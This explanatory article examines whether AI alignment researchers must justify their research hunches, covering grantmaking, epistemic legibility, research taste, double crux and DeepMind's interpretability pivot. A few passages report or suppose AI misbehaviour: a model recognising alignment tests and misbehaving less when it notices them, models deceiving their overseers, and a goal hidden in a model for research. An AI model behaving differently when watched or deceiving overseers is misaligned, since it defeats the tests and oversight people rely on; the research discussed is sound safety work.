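# Explicit reasoning and research hunches in AI alignment: must researchers be able to say why?

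## What the disagreement is about

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems, including ones much more capable than today's, act on the aims people intend for them. Researchers in the field disagree about how fully someone should be able to explain their choice of problem before colleagues and funders take it seriously. Many hold to an explicit-reasoning norm, which expects researchers to state the model, the evidence and the cruxes behind a research choice. Cruxes are beliefs that would change the researcher's mind if they proved false. Others reply that the best research judgment is often hard to put into words, and that demanding reasons rewards good talkers and safe topics.

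The disagreement becomes pressing when researchers apply for grants. Suppose a researcher asks a fund for $60,000 to spend a year studying what happens to a goal that developers stated in an AI system's original concepts if the system revises those concepts as it learns. The researcher feels sure that this question is central and that much other work will fail without an answer. When asked why, the researcher tries an analogy, drops it, and finally says that the other approaches all seem to avoid something. A reviewer then has to decide whether to fund the project without a clearer reason.

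The sum is realistic. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI risk among other things, gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research. In a note on the grant in the fund's *May 2021* grants report (2021), Adam Gleave mentions Shimi's doctorate in distributed computing theory and existing collaboration with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations. A reviewer can check facts like those without following the research idea, but the applicant in the example has only the idea to offer.

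Funders' rules do not settle the matter. ARM Fund, which specialises in AI risk, says in *Our grantmaking process* that its grantmakers are most excited by people with a clear theory of change, but will still fund a project with a vaguer case if they think it is good enough. One grantmaker writes an assessment and scores the application from -5 to +5. Other fund managers then read the application and the assessment and add their scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. If the first reviewer shares the applicant's hunch and gives +5, but three colleagues who have only the paperwork to go on each give +1, the average is 2 and the application fails. The applicant and the first reviewer therefore both have to put the hunch into words well enough to convince others.

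The applicant might have had a harder time with Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. The funder listed 21 research areas and warned that it would set a high bar for a few of them, including conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. It advised applicants who could choose between areas to apply in a different one. Yet the funder also doubted that any existing technique would still work for AI far beyond human level, and conceded that its list favored areas its evaluators already knew.

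### Why choices in alignment are hard to grade

In most applied research, a reviewer can ask whether similar projects have worked. Alignment reviewers have much less evidence of this kind, because the AIs that worry the field most, those that could outthink the people overseeing them, do not exist yet. Researchers experiment on current models and argue about which findings will carry over to more capable ones. Open Philanthropy argues that success now is weak evidence about those future systems, because most present techniques depend on the AI being unable to completely outsmart its overseers.

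Feedback is also slow. Chris Olah, known for work on the inner workings of neural networks, points out in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that a real test of a research idea often takes months, so researchers get feedback on their choices only a few times a year. That feedback shows only whether the idea worked as research. Whether it made a dangerous system safer may not become clear until years later, or until it is too late.

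The field also has no agreed method. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts the year's output into dozens of agendas. Some researchers take networks apart to see how they compute, others train weak models to supervise stronger ones, and others look for a mathematical theory of agency. These agendas are partly competing guesses about what the problem is. The reviewers say they tried to include early-stage work that is hard to explain, but mostly failed and captured things "you can write a paper on already".

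Alignment has no agreed measure of progress, so even people who know the field can disagree about whether a piece of work achieved anything. In a parable from *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its outputs mislead. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is not making progress, and leaves for other work. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. He gets small but tangible results, and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem likely to matter. One reader called that judgment massively overconfident, arguing that theoretical worst-case objections to debate do not rule out an imperfect version that works.

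Another commenter under the same post compared alignment research with research on making AI more capable, where it is much easier to see whether something works. The commenter recalled that even there, many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and almost nobody at first noticed the paper on scaling laws, which showed how performance improves with size. If that recollection is right, good ideas can get a lukewarm reception, as many bad ones do, so the reception is little evidence of an idea's quality.

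### Who takes part

Much of the argument comes from the rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to improve their reasoning and write about how to do it. Its main forum is LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI about 25 years ago, and describes LessWrong as a gathering place for many alignment researchers. The Alignment Forum is its smaller, more selective offshoot. Newcomers there have to win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good alignment work on LessWrong, even if they already work on alignment for a living. The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area, has taught reasoning techniques at workshops since 2012, including double crux, in which two people search for a belief that would change both their minds.

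Funders have their own version of the norm. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher and a critic of strong forms of the norm, notes in *Limits to Legibility* (2022) that Open Philanthropy promotes something similar under the name of reasoning transparency. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is by far the largest funder in the field. Julian Hazell, who worked there as a grantmaker for two and a half years, guesses in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. This is a rough estimate that took him about twenty minutes, but even twice that number would be a very small group directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

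Grantmakers rely partly on intuition, but they still have to give reasons for their recommendations. Hazell describes judging whether a plan is sound on paper and whether a particular person or team can carry it out, and the second judgment is partly intuitive. The grantmaker then has to explain the case to senior colleagues who have not had time to look into it.

The people asked to give reasons are independent researchers on grants of about a year, staff at non-profits, a growing number of academics, and the safety teams inside AI companies. The company teams are by far the largest group. The *Shallow review* estimates that over 500 full-time staff do the everyday work of adjusting models' behaviour, though it hedges somewhat about what the figure means. Company researchers rarely write grant applications, but they have to persuade managers and pass a publication review.

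Many of these people know each other well. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in mainstream venues. According to Transformer, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. In such a small group, researchers can discuss their reasons for years without writing them down, so outsiders can see that they are confident but not why.

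### Legibility, taste and theories of impact

The political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott used "legibility" for what states gain when they force complicated arrangements into simple schemes that officials can measure and control. Amplify Partners' *Portals not enclosures or an ode to legibility* repeats the stock example from a review of Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. Early modern German officials who wanted revenue from forests considered only acreage, yield and market value, and could not make sense of a wild forest.

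Scott's readers mostly use "legibility" as a criticism. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger who checks the claims in non-fiction books, used it for a virtue in *Epistemic Legibility* (2022), partly to keep its drawbacks in view. Epistemic legibility is how easily a reader can see what a claim rests on, check it and argue with it, whether or not the claim is right. A precise figure for England's GDP in 1700, with the tax records and method named, is highly legible even if, as in Van Nostrand's example, the author produced the number by banging on a keyboard. "Historically, England was rich" is probably true but gives a critic nothing specific to check. Illegible research, by extension, is research whose value its author cannot yet explain in a form that others can check. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on these subjects, uses "illegible" differently in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*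 (2025), for safety problems that company leaders and policymakers do not see or understand, and so might leave unsolved when they release an AI.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully state. The term goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd at once but cannot say how they do it.

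The disagreement is about research taste, which its admirers, at least, regard as a form of tacit knowledge. *Research Taste*, a short LessWrong entry by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Olah defines it as roughly the ability to choose good problems. In this debate, the term also covers the choice of approaches and experiments. Both definitions make success part of taste, so they do not help anyone recognise it before the results arrive.

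A theory of impact, which funders usually call a theory of change, states the steps by which a piece of research would reduce risk from AI. The *Shallow review*'s website gives one for weak-to-strong generalisation, the agenda in which weaker models supervise stronger ones. Researchers first find techniques that supervise a stronger model better than current training on human feedback does. They then track whether those techniques fail as models improve. Finally, they keep stronger systems aligned by amplifying the weak supervision and measuring where it breaks. A critic can dispute any of these steps. For example, the middle step is of little use if the techniques keep appearing to work until the model is strong enough to deceive its supervisor. The applicant with the question about shifting concepts has given a starting point and a conclusion, but no steps between them for a critic to dispute.

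### Three researchers who give the same answer

Researchers in at least three different positions might tell a reviewer, "I can't really say why, but this is the central question."

One of them has reasons but has not written them down. The argument exists in notebooks and half-finished conversations, and would take a month to set out. Or it would need a listener with more background, because the inferential distance is large, meaning that too many unfamiliar steps lie between what the reviewer already accepts and the claim. In either case, they could explain the argument given enough time and a patient reader.

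Another researcher has good judgment, picking fruitful problems more often than colleagues do, but could not explain how, even with a month or a year to try. They could probably write an essay justifying a choice, but it would leave out whatever led them to choose the problem. Kulveit describes the symptom. When someone refutes the stated argument, the researcher's conclusion hardly changes, because it never depended on that argument.

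The last researcher has neither. The feeling of importance came from, say, a persuasive blog post or a dislike of running experiments. It can be as strong as the feeling of the researcher with good judgment, and the two researchers may experience it the same way.

Of the three, a reviewer would like to give the one with unwritten reasons a small grant to write them up, back the one with good judgment, and turn down the one with neither. Asking them to explain themselves does not reliably show which is which, because a fluent person with no reasons behind a hunch may well produce a better paragraph than a halting person with a real argument. A long record would separate good judgment from luck, but it builds up slowly at a few results a year, and newcomers have none. One commenter on Wentworth's post wrote that if good work is illegible for years, it is hard for funders to decide whom to support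 and to argue for supporting them.

If all three are equally likely to give the vague answer, it doesn't help the reviewer work out which of them is applying. The reviewer has to guess how common each is and weigh the stakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each grant costs one unit, a researcher who is onto something returns thirty units of value, and everyone else returns nothing. Funding all such applicants breaks even if one in thirty is onto something, so the fund should support them all if the share is one in twenty and none if it is one in a hundred. ARM Fund reasons this way when it accepts a high risk of failure for the sake of rare large successes. It also warns that a bad grant can do harm, for instance by speeding up AI progress, which would raise the share of good applicants the fund needs to break even. Two reviewers who agree on all of this can still reach opposite decisions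 if one thinks sound hunches are common and the other thinks they are rare.

Several questions of fact lie underneath, and evidence can bear on each of them:

- Do people judge better when they expect to have to justify a judgment, or do they only get better at defending it?
- Do experienced safety researchers, looking at the same ideas, prefer the same ones?
- Can a skilled interviewer draw out of an expert the knowledge that the expert is unable to volunteer?
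- Can a newcomer acquire research taste from a mentor without simply acquiring the mentor's preferences?
- When researchers at an AI company explain their choices, do the reasons they give reveal the pull of the employer or hide it?

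## The case for making reasoning easy to check

A researcher who says "I can't really say why, but this is the central question" gives a sceptical colleague little to respond to. The colleague can answer "I doubt it", which is no clearer. A proper rebuttal takes far more effort, because the colleague has to imagine and answer every reason the researcher might have, and still expect to have missed one. Van Nostrand, who describes this problem in *Epistemic Legibility*, admits to being much more likely to walk away from an illegible argument. If everyone does that, only people who explain themselves carefully attract objections, which Van Nostrand calls a tax on legibility.

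The essay's main claim is that being easy to argue with is "a virtue, separate from being correct". Van Nostrand places "England was richer than France", which at least names two things to compare, between the invented GDP figure and "England was rich".

Van Nostrand even praises the psychologist Carol Dweck, whose work she considers very wrong. Dweck argues in *Mindset* that children do better when adults praise their effort rather than their intelligence. She printed the exact words the experimenters used, so the blogger Scott Alexander could point out that the sentences the two groups heard differed by about three words, which he found far too small a change to explain such large effects. Van Nostrand could separately object that the experimenters had lied to the children about their scores.

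Early in the covid pandemic, the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control maintained that the virus was not airborne because its particles were larger than five microns, but they did not explain where that limit came from. According to Van Nostrand, a researcher spent dozens to hundreds of hours tracing the limit, probably to studies of tuberculosis, which has to travel deeper into the lungs than most germs do. If the agencies had named their source, critics could have found the mistake much sooner.

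Van Nostrand's advice to writers follows from cases like these. They should make clear what they actually believe, replace "a lot" with a number even if the range is wide, spell out the steps from evidence to conclusion, and cite a page rather than a whole book. The evidence can be a gut feeling or the word of a trusted friend, as long as the writer labels it. Writers should also separate evidence from examples. Van Nostrand's test is whether the writer would change their mind if the point turned out to be false. If they would just look for another case, the point was only an example, and a critic could spend a week refuting it without changing the writer's mind.

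A text can seem easier to check than it is. James C. Scott's *Against the Grain*, a history of the earliest states, partly inspired Van Nostrand's essay because Scott seemed so careful to label his sources and conclusions. But when Van Nostrand checked the book properly, she found that Scott had not defined "state" anywhere in the introduction or the first three chapters.

Van Nostrand does not want everything to be legible. Explaining takes time from other work, and early criticism can make people abandon a promising idea before it has developed. An author may therefore say that an idea is too undeveloped for sharp criticism, but then cannot ask other people to do much based on it. On this view, the applicant with the question about shifting concepts can hardly ask for $60,000 to pursue the idea while also shielding it from criticism.

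### What a writer has to do

Luke Muehlhauser's *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), written for Open Philanthropy, gives advice on writing reports that readers have to act on. Muehlhauser wants readers to be able to tell how much a report should change their minds. He advises writers to open with a summary that links each main conclusion to the section defending it, and to say which considerations mattered most, how confident they are in each major claim, and what kind of support they have for it.

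Muehlhauser accepts many kinds of support, from a careful reading of studies the writer is qualified to judge down to a vague impression or a source the writer can no longer remember. In a report on which animals are conscious, he included a table comparing species on four factors, but told readers that he had come up with the probabilities by intuition and filled in the table afterwards. Anyone who saw only the table would have taken it for his method. If a case would take too long to explain, he advises writers to say so.

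Muehlhauser also warns against overdoing it. A review of one malaria charity by GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public, has 125 endnotes, and he thinks most analysts should not go that far. Explaining nearly every decision suits GiveWell, because donors rely on its published reasons, but Open Philanthropy concluded in *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that this was not an appropriate goal for itself.

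In conversation, the norm applies to both sides. Ben Pace's *A Sketch of Good Communication* (2018) recommends that two people who give different probabilities for the same event talk until each understands how the other sees the world, and only then work out a new probability. This may take an hour or two. Pace's example is the date by which AI will match human abilities. Two researchers might both say 2040, one from trends in computing power and the other from a theory of the brain, and still recommend opposite strategies. Discussion might also move two people's estimates further than either expected. Someone who had counted only average researchers might learn from the other person to allow for rare leaps by the best ones, and end up with an earlier date than that person's.

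LessWrong users have tried to write such habits down. Duncan Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* (2023) proposes ten guidelines, which are not rules of the site. Some ask writers to separate what they observed from what they inferred, give a rough level of confidence, keep at least two explanations in mind, and make claims clear and falsifiable or admit that they are not doing so. Sabien explicitly allows vague intuitions if the writer flags them. In one of his examples, an investor cannot say why an investment looks outstanding, but mentions having put in half a month's pay and that the last hunch this strong returned 300% in six months. The listener doesn't learn the reason, but can see that the investor means it and has one past result to go on.

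Sabien is stricter about effort. He often answers "correct, thank you" to people who object that such standards would stop them from saying anything. His evidence that the standards are worth the effort is also fairly weak. He listed thirteen people whose writing he admired and wrote down what they did differently. This describes the writers he considers good, but it does not show that other people would reason better by copying them.

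Rob Bensinger's *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023) overlaps with Sabien's list but puts more emphasis on checking claims one at a time. It says readers should be able to challenge a single data point without being seen as opposing the whole argument. Bensinger also wants people to focus on cruxes, and notes that a crux need not be how someone arrived at a belief. For example, nobody thinks "I'm not dreaming, therefore it's raining", but someone who discovered they were dreaming would stop believing in the rain. So a researcher who doesn't know where a hunch came from may still be able to say what would make them give it up.

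Under these rules, the applicant might write: "I'm about 70% sure this question is central, based on an intuition from two years of reading. The four approaches I know best all seem to assume that an AI's concepts stay fixed. If one of them doesn't, I would drop the project." The applicant still hasn't explained the hunch, but a reviewer can now ask someone who works on one of those approaches whether the applicant has misread it.

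These writers object to presenting a hunch as an established finding, but none of them demands a full explanation of every judgment. Bensinger says that much of what people have learned is hard to put into a few words, or into words at all, and that his own argument for the norms rests largely on hard-won experience.

### Saying which part does the hard work

An alignment proposal can follow all of this advice and still leave its readers unsure why it should work. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, had this trouble with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Alice gives up on in Wentworth's parable. Part of the problem is ontology identification, which means matching the concepts inside an AI to the ones people use. Ngo spent quite a while trying to work out which part of the agenda was supposed to achieve that. When he asked Paul Christiano,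 who was leading the work, the main answer was that maybe ontology identification is easy. Ngo was very sceptical, but he now knew what they disagreed about.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ngo proposed that anyone putting forward an alignment technique should identify the part that is surprising or new enough to make the technique plausible even if alignment turns out to be very difficult. If the technique would help only if alignment is fairly easy, they should say so. Ngo commends the computer scientist Stuart Russell for doing this well. Russell claims that an AI that is uncertain about what people want will let them correct it. Ngo doesn't accept the claim at all, but thinks Russell stated it clearly enough for anyone to see where they disagree.

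In ordinary machine learning, researchers can try loosely motivated ideas and keep whatever scores better. Ngo thinks this is treacherous in alignment, because the training that makes an AI more generally intelligent also pushes it towards misalignment by default. Without some powerful insight, a researcher who keeps revising a proposal is therefore more likely to hide the flaw than to remove it. For example, a developer who fears that a model will deceive its overseers might add a second model to check the first, then a third to check the second. The overseers would then have to trust the third model, so the original problem would remain but be harder to see.

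Ngo also argues from the history of science that people who make a breakthrough can usually explain its key insight in a way that shows why it would matter if true, even to listeners who aren't yet convinced. Darwin and Einstein could both do this. Ngo also draws on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's list of signs that a claimed proof of P≠NP is wrong. P≠NP is the statement that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. One sign is that the author cannot immediately explain why the proof doesn't also apply to similar problems that computers are known to solve quickly.

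Adam Shimi, the independent researcher who received $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, replied that the test was too strong. He expected that most great solutions had begun with a crucial step that did not look like a big insight at the time. He complained that Ngo had judged Darwin and Einstein by their mature theories, but Turing by his work before he had proved anything interesting with it. Galileo had to change what counted as rest and motion before a moving Earth made sense, and his contemporaries would have seen this more as changing the rules than explaining the sky. He argued that applying Ngo's test throughout would have stopped many of the productive mistakes that led to breakthroughs.

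Shimi called this a prediction about the history of science and invited counterexamples. Neither he nor Ngo counted cases. Counting would be hard, because historians look for the unpromising steps that led to a great theory but rarely record the far larger number that led nowhere. Shimi's examples show that a good idea can fail the test, but not how often bad ideas fail it, which a funder would also need to know.

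Ngo and Shimi ended up closer to agreement than they began. Ngo said he would be pretty happy if the post merely got people to distinguish between "I have an insight that might be big enough" and "I have very little traction, but this is the best thing I've got". Shimi agreed with that. If the norm only governs how researchers label their ideas, the applicant with the question about shifting concepts would have to add just one honest sentence, though it would do little to strengthen the application.

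Eric Drexler, whose picture of advanced AI as a collection of separate services Ngo had criticised, raised a different objection. He sees alignment as an engineering problem. Engineers reached space by improving and combining many components, and no single one solved spaceflight. If Drexler is right, a good proposal might have no answer to Ngo's question. Ngo had already granted that alignment might be more of an engineering problem in practice, so their disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is.

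### A team that explained its change of direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it was abandoning its main goal. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how neural networks compute by examining their internals, and the team had hoped to reverse-engineer them almost completely. It concluded that this was still far out of reach. It would now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are concrete tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. It urged other researchers to do the same.

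Much of the evidence came from the team's own disappointing results. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, in the hope that each will match a concept people recognise. The researchers graded the tool on how accurately it could reconstruct the original activity from only a few features at a time. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given score meant for understanding the model. The researchers learned more from proxy tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly didn't. The tool also did poorly at making models forget things, though it was good at finding things people weren't looking for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

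The DeepMind researchers also pointed to work at Anthropic, where the rate of misbehaviour in alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, although the DeepMind researchers say they would have expected them to help.

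In a footnote, the DeepMind team says that the Claude case is not a crux. The team says it believes in the new approach because of what it has learned over many projects, and that the Claude case is an unusually clear illustration. Van Nostrand asks researchers to make this distinction, which lets critics see that refuting the illustration would not address the team's main reason. It also means that a good part of the argument rests on experience that readers cannot inspect.

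The team did not all agree on how much undirected curiosity to allow. The post recommends giving an exploratory project a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and dropping it if no proxy task can confirm its findings, even after one extension. Lindsey told the authors that he finds proxy tasks useful as a final check but not much help before then. His team prefers to explore freely until it understands what is going on. The authors consider Lindsey's team unusually successful, but doubt that many of their readers could safely work that way.

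Ngo objected in the comments that asking for theories of change steers researchers away from the most important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. Ngo does want researchers to explain which part of a proposal is meant to solve the hard part of the problem, but they can do that without predicting the proposal's effects on the world. Newton could have explained why gravity was a big idea without foreseeing satellites. People who defend explicit reasoning often ask for both, but Ngo's position suggests that funders could require the explanation without the prediction.

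Rohin Shah, another DeepMind safety researcher, replied that Ngo was overlooking people who sincerely expect modest improvements to reduce the danger a great deal. He said most progress in the world happens that way. Ngo then clarified that much of his complaint was about other parts of the field. A later critique, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), criticizes the proxy tasks themselves. It argues that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on a test, only the work that beats them will continue, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

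Because the team had laid out its premises, each critic could name the one they rejected. The critics did not settle whether the change of direction was right, and no result available in late 2025 could have settled it.

### What each argument for the norm depends on

People defend the norm for several independent reasons. The most familiar is that other people can correct errors they can see. This works only if critics have time to read, authors listen, and the stated reasons are the ones the belief rests on, which Kulveit doubts is usually true. The DeepMind case is only partly encouraging. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for the post and said that "most people pivot quietly", but he had doubted the approach for years, had criticised it in public, and thought the outcome entirely foreseeable. The team, however, credits its own failed tests for the change.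 Readers can also miss plainly stated reasons. A commenter on Van Nostrand's essay quotes the blogger dynomight, who cited dozens of papers on the dangers of humidifiers and for months got complaints about not citing any.

Another argument is that explicit reasoning is fairer to unknown researchers. If funders go by reputation, a newcomer with a strong case will lose to an established name with a weak one, whereas a reviewer can judge a written argument without knowing who wrote it. This is fair only if the reviewer can tell from the writing how good the thinking is. One commenter told Bensinger that phrases like "my model of you says you believe X" would strike outsiders as confusing or pretentious. Bensinger answered that his norms don't require jargon and help people from different backgrounds understand one another. He may be right about the norms, but someone who has read LessWrong for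 years will still find it easier to sound well reasoned there than an equally good physicist who hasn't. Reputation also still matters, since Muehlhauser lists the author's expertise and trustworthiness among the things a reader wants to know.

The norm is also meant to protect against deferring to people with status. Sabien expects many listeners to side with a confident speaker who has no case over a quiet one who is right, and Hendrycks blamed the field's long enthusiasm for interpretability partly on "genius worship". Pace describes people who adopt an expert's probability without changing their other beliefs. They can no longer notice when the expert's number conflicts with what they know. *Form Your Own Opinions* (Pace, 2018) takes up the obvious objection that people overrate their own ideas and would do better to defer. Deferring is probably good advice for a newcomer who has to decide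 something tomorrow. But if most of a field does it, hundreds of people may hold an opinion that only three or four of them have thought through, and their agreement will look like much stronger evidence than it is.

Finally, writing reasons down may expose wishful thinking to the writer. In the comments on Van Nostrand's essay, one reader reported that writing legibly had exposed weak spots in their own beliefs that they hadn't noticed, and that if they had published something vaguer on those subjects, they would now want to take it down. This is one report from someone who already liked the idea. Writing can also help people build a better defence of what they want to believe, and psychologists have run experiments on which effect is stronger. An employee's reasons can also be explicit and still leave out the employer's interests. Van Nostrand warns about a type of alternative medicine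 advertisement that opens with exact, properly cited counts of neurons and neurotransmitters but never explains what the pill does to them.

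## Double crux and saying publicly what would change one's mind

Naming a crux is most useful when the person who disagrees with you names one too. In an example from LessWrong, two friends disagree about whether it is safe to swim in a lake. One thinks there are crocodiles in the water and the other thinks there aren't. Either would change their mind about swimming if they changed it about the crocodiles. Whether there are crocodiles is therefore a double crux, and the friends can check that instead of arguing about safety.

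In effect, the friends have agreed that the lake is safe if it has no crocodiles and unsafe if it does. They have replaced their disagreement about safety with one about crocodiles, which helps only because the claim about crocodiles is easier to check.

### The method and its basis

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) built a workshop class around this idea. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of the CFAR handbook, sets out five steps. Two people first find a claim they disagree about, or to which they give different probabilities, such as 60% and 90%. They then make it concrete by defining their terms and choosing a specific case, preferably a decision about what to do. Vague words can hide a disagreement or create one. Sabien repeats a story about CIA analysts in the 1950s who all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but meant probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%.

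Next, each person looks for their own cruxes and compares them with the other's. People who want to win an argument may instead hide the reason that matters among eleven others, so that their opponent wastes time on the wrong ones. Sabien points out that you know the structure of your own beliefs much better than your opponent does, so you can both save a lot of effort by telling each other which beliefs to challenge.

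When the two people find a shared crux, they imagine it turning out true, then false, and check whether their conclusions would change. Sabien calls this step "resonate". Then they look for a further crux beneath that one, and repeat until they reach something they can look up or test. They can succeed without agreeing on the original question, as long as they accept the same if-then statements. For example, they might agree that schools should require uniforms if and only if uniforms prevent bullying.

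Double crux can keep people debating a question when they should be looking up the answer. One reader of the chapter described arguing with practitioners of the method over something like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. Nobody present knew any medicine, but they kept searching their own beliefs for a crux when they could have opened a textbook.

Sabien bases the method partly on research about defensiveness and partly on a theorem that the mathematician and game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1976. The theorem concerns two people who start with the same probabilities and revise them exactly as probability theory requires. If each knows the other's current probability for some claim, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence and never describe it. Roughly, if you say 90% and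 an equally perfect reasoner says 60%, you can infer that they have seen something you haven't, and you should revise your probability.

Real people don't meet these conditions. A mathematician and an engineer may start with very different expectations of what theory can achieve. Both make mistakes when they revise their beliefs, and neither can be sure that the other is honest and careful. Two sensible people can therefore go on disagreeing without either having missed anything. The theorem also doesn't involve cruxes, since perfect reasoners could reach agreement just by exchanging probability estimates. Sabien acknowledges that extending the theory to all kinds of disagreement rests on informal ideas about how people interact, and that the method "has yet to receive formal study".

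### Two reviewers and a $60,000 application

Suppose Ruth and Oskar are reviewing the application from the researcher with the question about shifting concepts. Ruth wants to fund it and Oskar doesn't. They first argue about whether alignment needs more theory, make no progress, and switch to the narrower question of whether the fund should pay this applicant $60,000 for a year's work.

One of Ruth's cruxes is the applicant's claim that no existing approach can handle an AI whose concepts change. Oskar thinks an existing method for locating a concept inside a neural network would keep track of the concept as the network learned. Ruth says she would vote no if he were right, and Oskar says he would vote yes if he were wrong. They can test this in a couple of weeks by using the method to locate a concept in a small model, training the model on new material until its internal categories change,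 and checking whether the method still picks out the same concept.

Suppose Oskar expected to change his vote but finds that he still doesn't want to fund the project. Sabien warns that this can happen. The crux he named was not what his opinion rested on, which Kulveit thinks is common, so they have to try again.

Oskar now says he is bothered by the applicant's plan to study idealised agents, which are mathematical models of perfectly rational decision-makers. He doubts that the first dangerous AIs will be much like them. Ngo expressed a similar doubt when Filan interviewed him in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, comparing such work to designing a train by thinking about what happens as it approaches the speed of light. Ruth answers, as Filan did, that if she can think of a strategy that would serve an ideal agent, an AI smarter than she is can think of it too. Ngo replied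 to Filan that the AI must also have goals the strategy would achieve, and that a messy training process will determine its goals.

Ruth and Oskar agree that they should fund the work if its results will carry over to the first AIs that can outthink their overseers, and not otherwise. This is a double crux, but they can't test it before the fund votes next month. They could try the theory on a current model, but the result wouldn't be a crux for Ruth. She never expected the theory to describe systems that weak, so she wouldn't give up on it if it failed there.

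They also disagree about how likely this applicant is to find anything. On the earlier figures, the fund breaks even at a chance of one in thirty. Ruth puts it at one in ten and Oskar at one in a hundred. Both read the same proposal and sat through the same interview, in which the applicant tried an analogy and then dropped it. Ruth thought the applicant had noticed a flaw before anyone else in the room did, while Oskar thought the applicant didn't have an idea to explain. Neither knows anything else that would change the other's mind.

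They have used double crux to trace their disagreement to research taste, but they still don't know who is right. They could each write down what they expect the applicant to have produced in a year and check their predictions then, which might help with later applications but not with this one. Or they could offer the applicant $15,000 for three months and read the resulting work.

### How often it works

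There seems to be no published controlled trial of double crux. Most of what is known comes from the people who taught it. Eli Tyre, a CFAR instructor who spent a lot of time developing the technique, admitted that it was hard to use. He had seen it resolve disagreements completely, but most of the cases he could recall were between CFAR staff, who knew the idea very well. In one success he described, two people were discussing immigration, and one was amazed that the other thought open borders would hardly change the number of people moving to the United States. They settled the point with published statistics and a rough calculation.

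Tyre thought people got most of the benefit by borrowing parts of the method in ordinary conversation, such as asking themselves what would change their minds. He wasn't convinced that double crux was the best framework for resolving disagreements. He more often used a one-sided approach, trying to understand the other person's intuitions without asking them to follow any procedure.

CFAR also gave questionnaires to people who had just spent about 20 minutes trying the technique in pairs. Of 124 respondents, 49% said they had found a double crux. Those people rated the value of the conversation at 8.08 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.56 for the rest, so finding a double crux apparently made only a small difference to how useful people thought the conversation was. There was no comparison group, and the respondents were rating a class at a workshop that many of them had paid to attend.

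The closest thing to a comparison was one workshop where half the participants learned double crux and Sabien talked to the other half about how conversations go wrong. Sabien reported, without giving figures, that the double crux group then did noticeably better at resolving real disagreements. But CFAR had told only that group to turn its disagreements into specific predictions, and that instruction alone might explain the difference.

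### Many weak reasons and no crux

A LessWrong critic who had worked in public health argued that double crux often fails because careful people seldom have cruxes. On most difficult questions they weigh many considerations, none of them decisive. Suppose Oskar first gives the applicant even odds of success, but has five independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds of failure. Together they make failure 32 times as likely as success, or about 97% likely. If he loses any one of them, failure is still about 94% likely, so he can't truthfully name one whose loss would change his mind, even though he has good reasons for his view.

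The critic proposed a way to test how often people's cruxes are real. If you would give up a belief whenever its crux turned out false, you can't be more confident in the belief than in the crux. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, and their stated crux is that it would cause a recession, but they are only 60% sure of that. By this rule, they should be at most 60% sure that the tax rise would be bad. The rule is a little strict, because "changing my mind" might only mean dropping to 50%, but even then they could be at most 80% sure (0.6 × 100% plus 0.4 × 50%). The critic predicted that at least a quarter of the cruxes people name would break the stricter rule, and offered to bet on it at five to one. The experiment would be inexpensive, but nobody seems to have run it.

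Tyre replied that a long list of reasons often depends on a single assumption. You may have dozens of reasons to think a dropped object accelerates at about 9.8 metres per second squared, but they would all stop mattering if you found out you were on the Moon. Oskar's five doubts might likewise all assume that someone with a good idea can explain it in an interview. If so, the doubts aren't independent, and the assumption is a crux he hadn't noticed.

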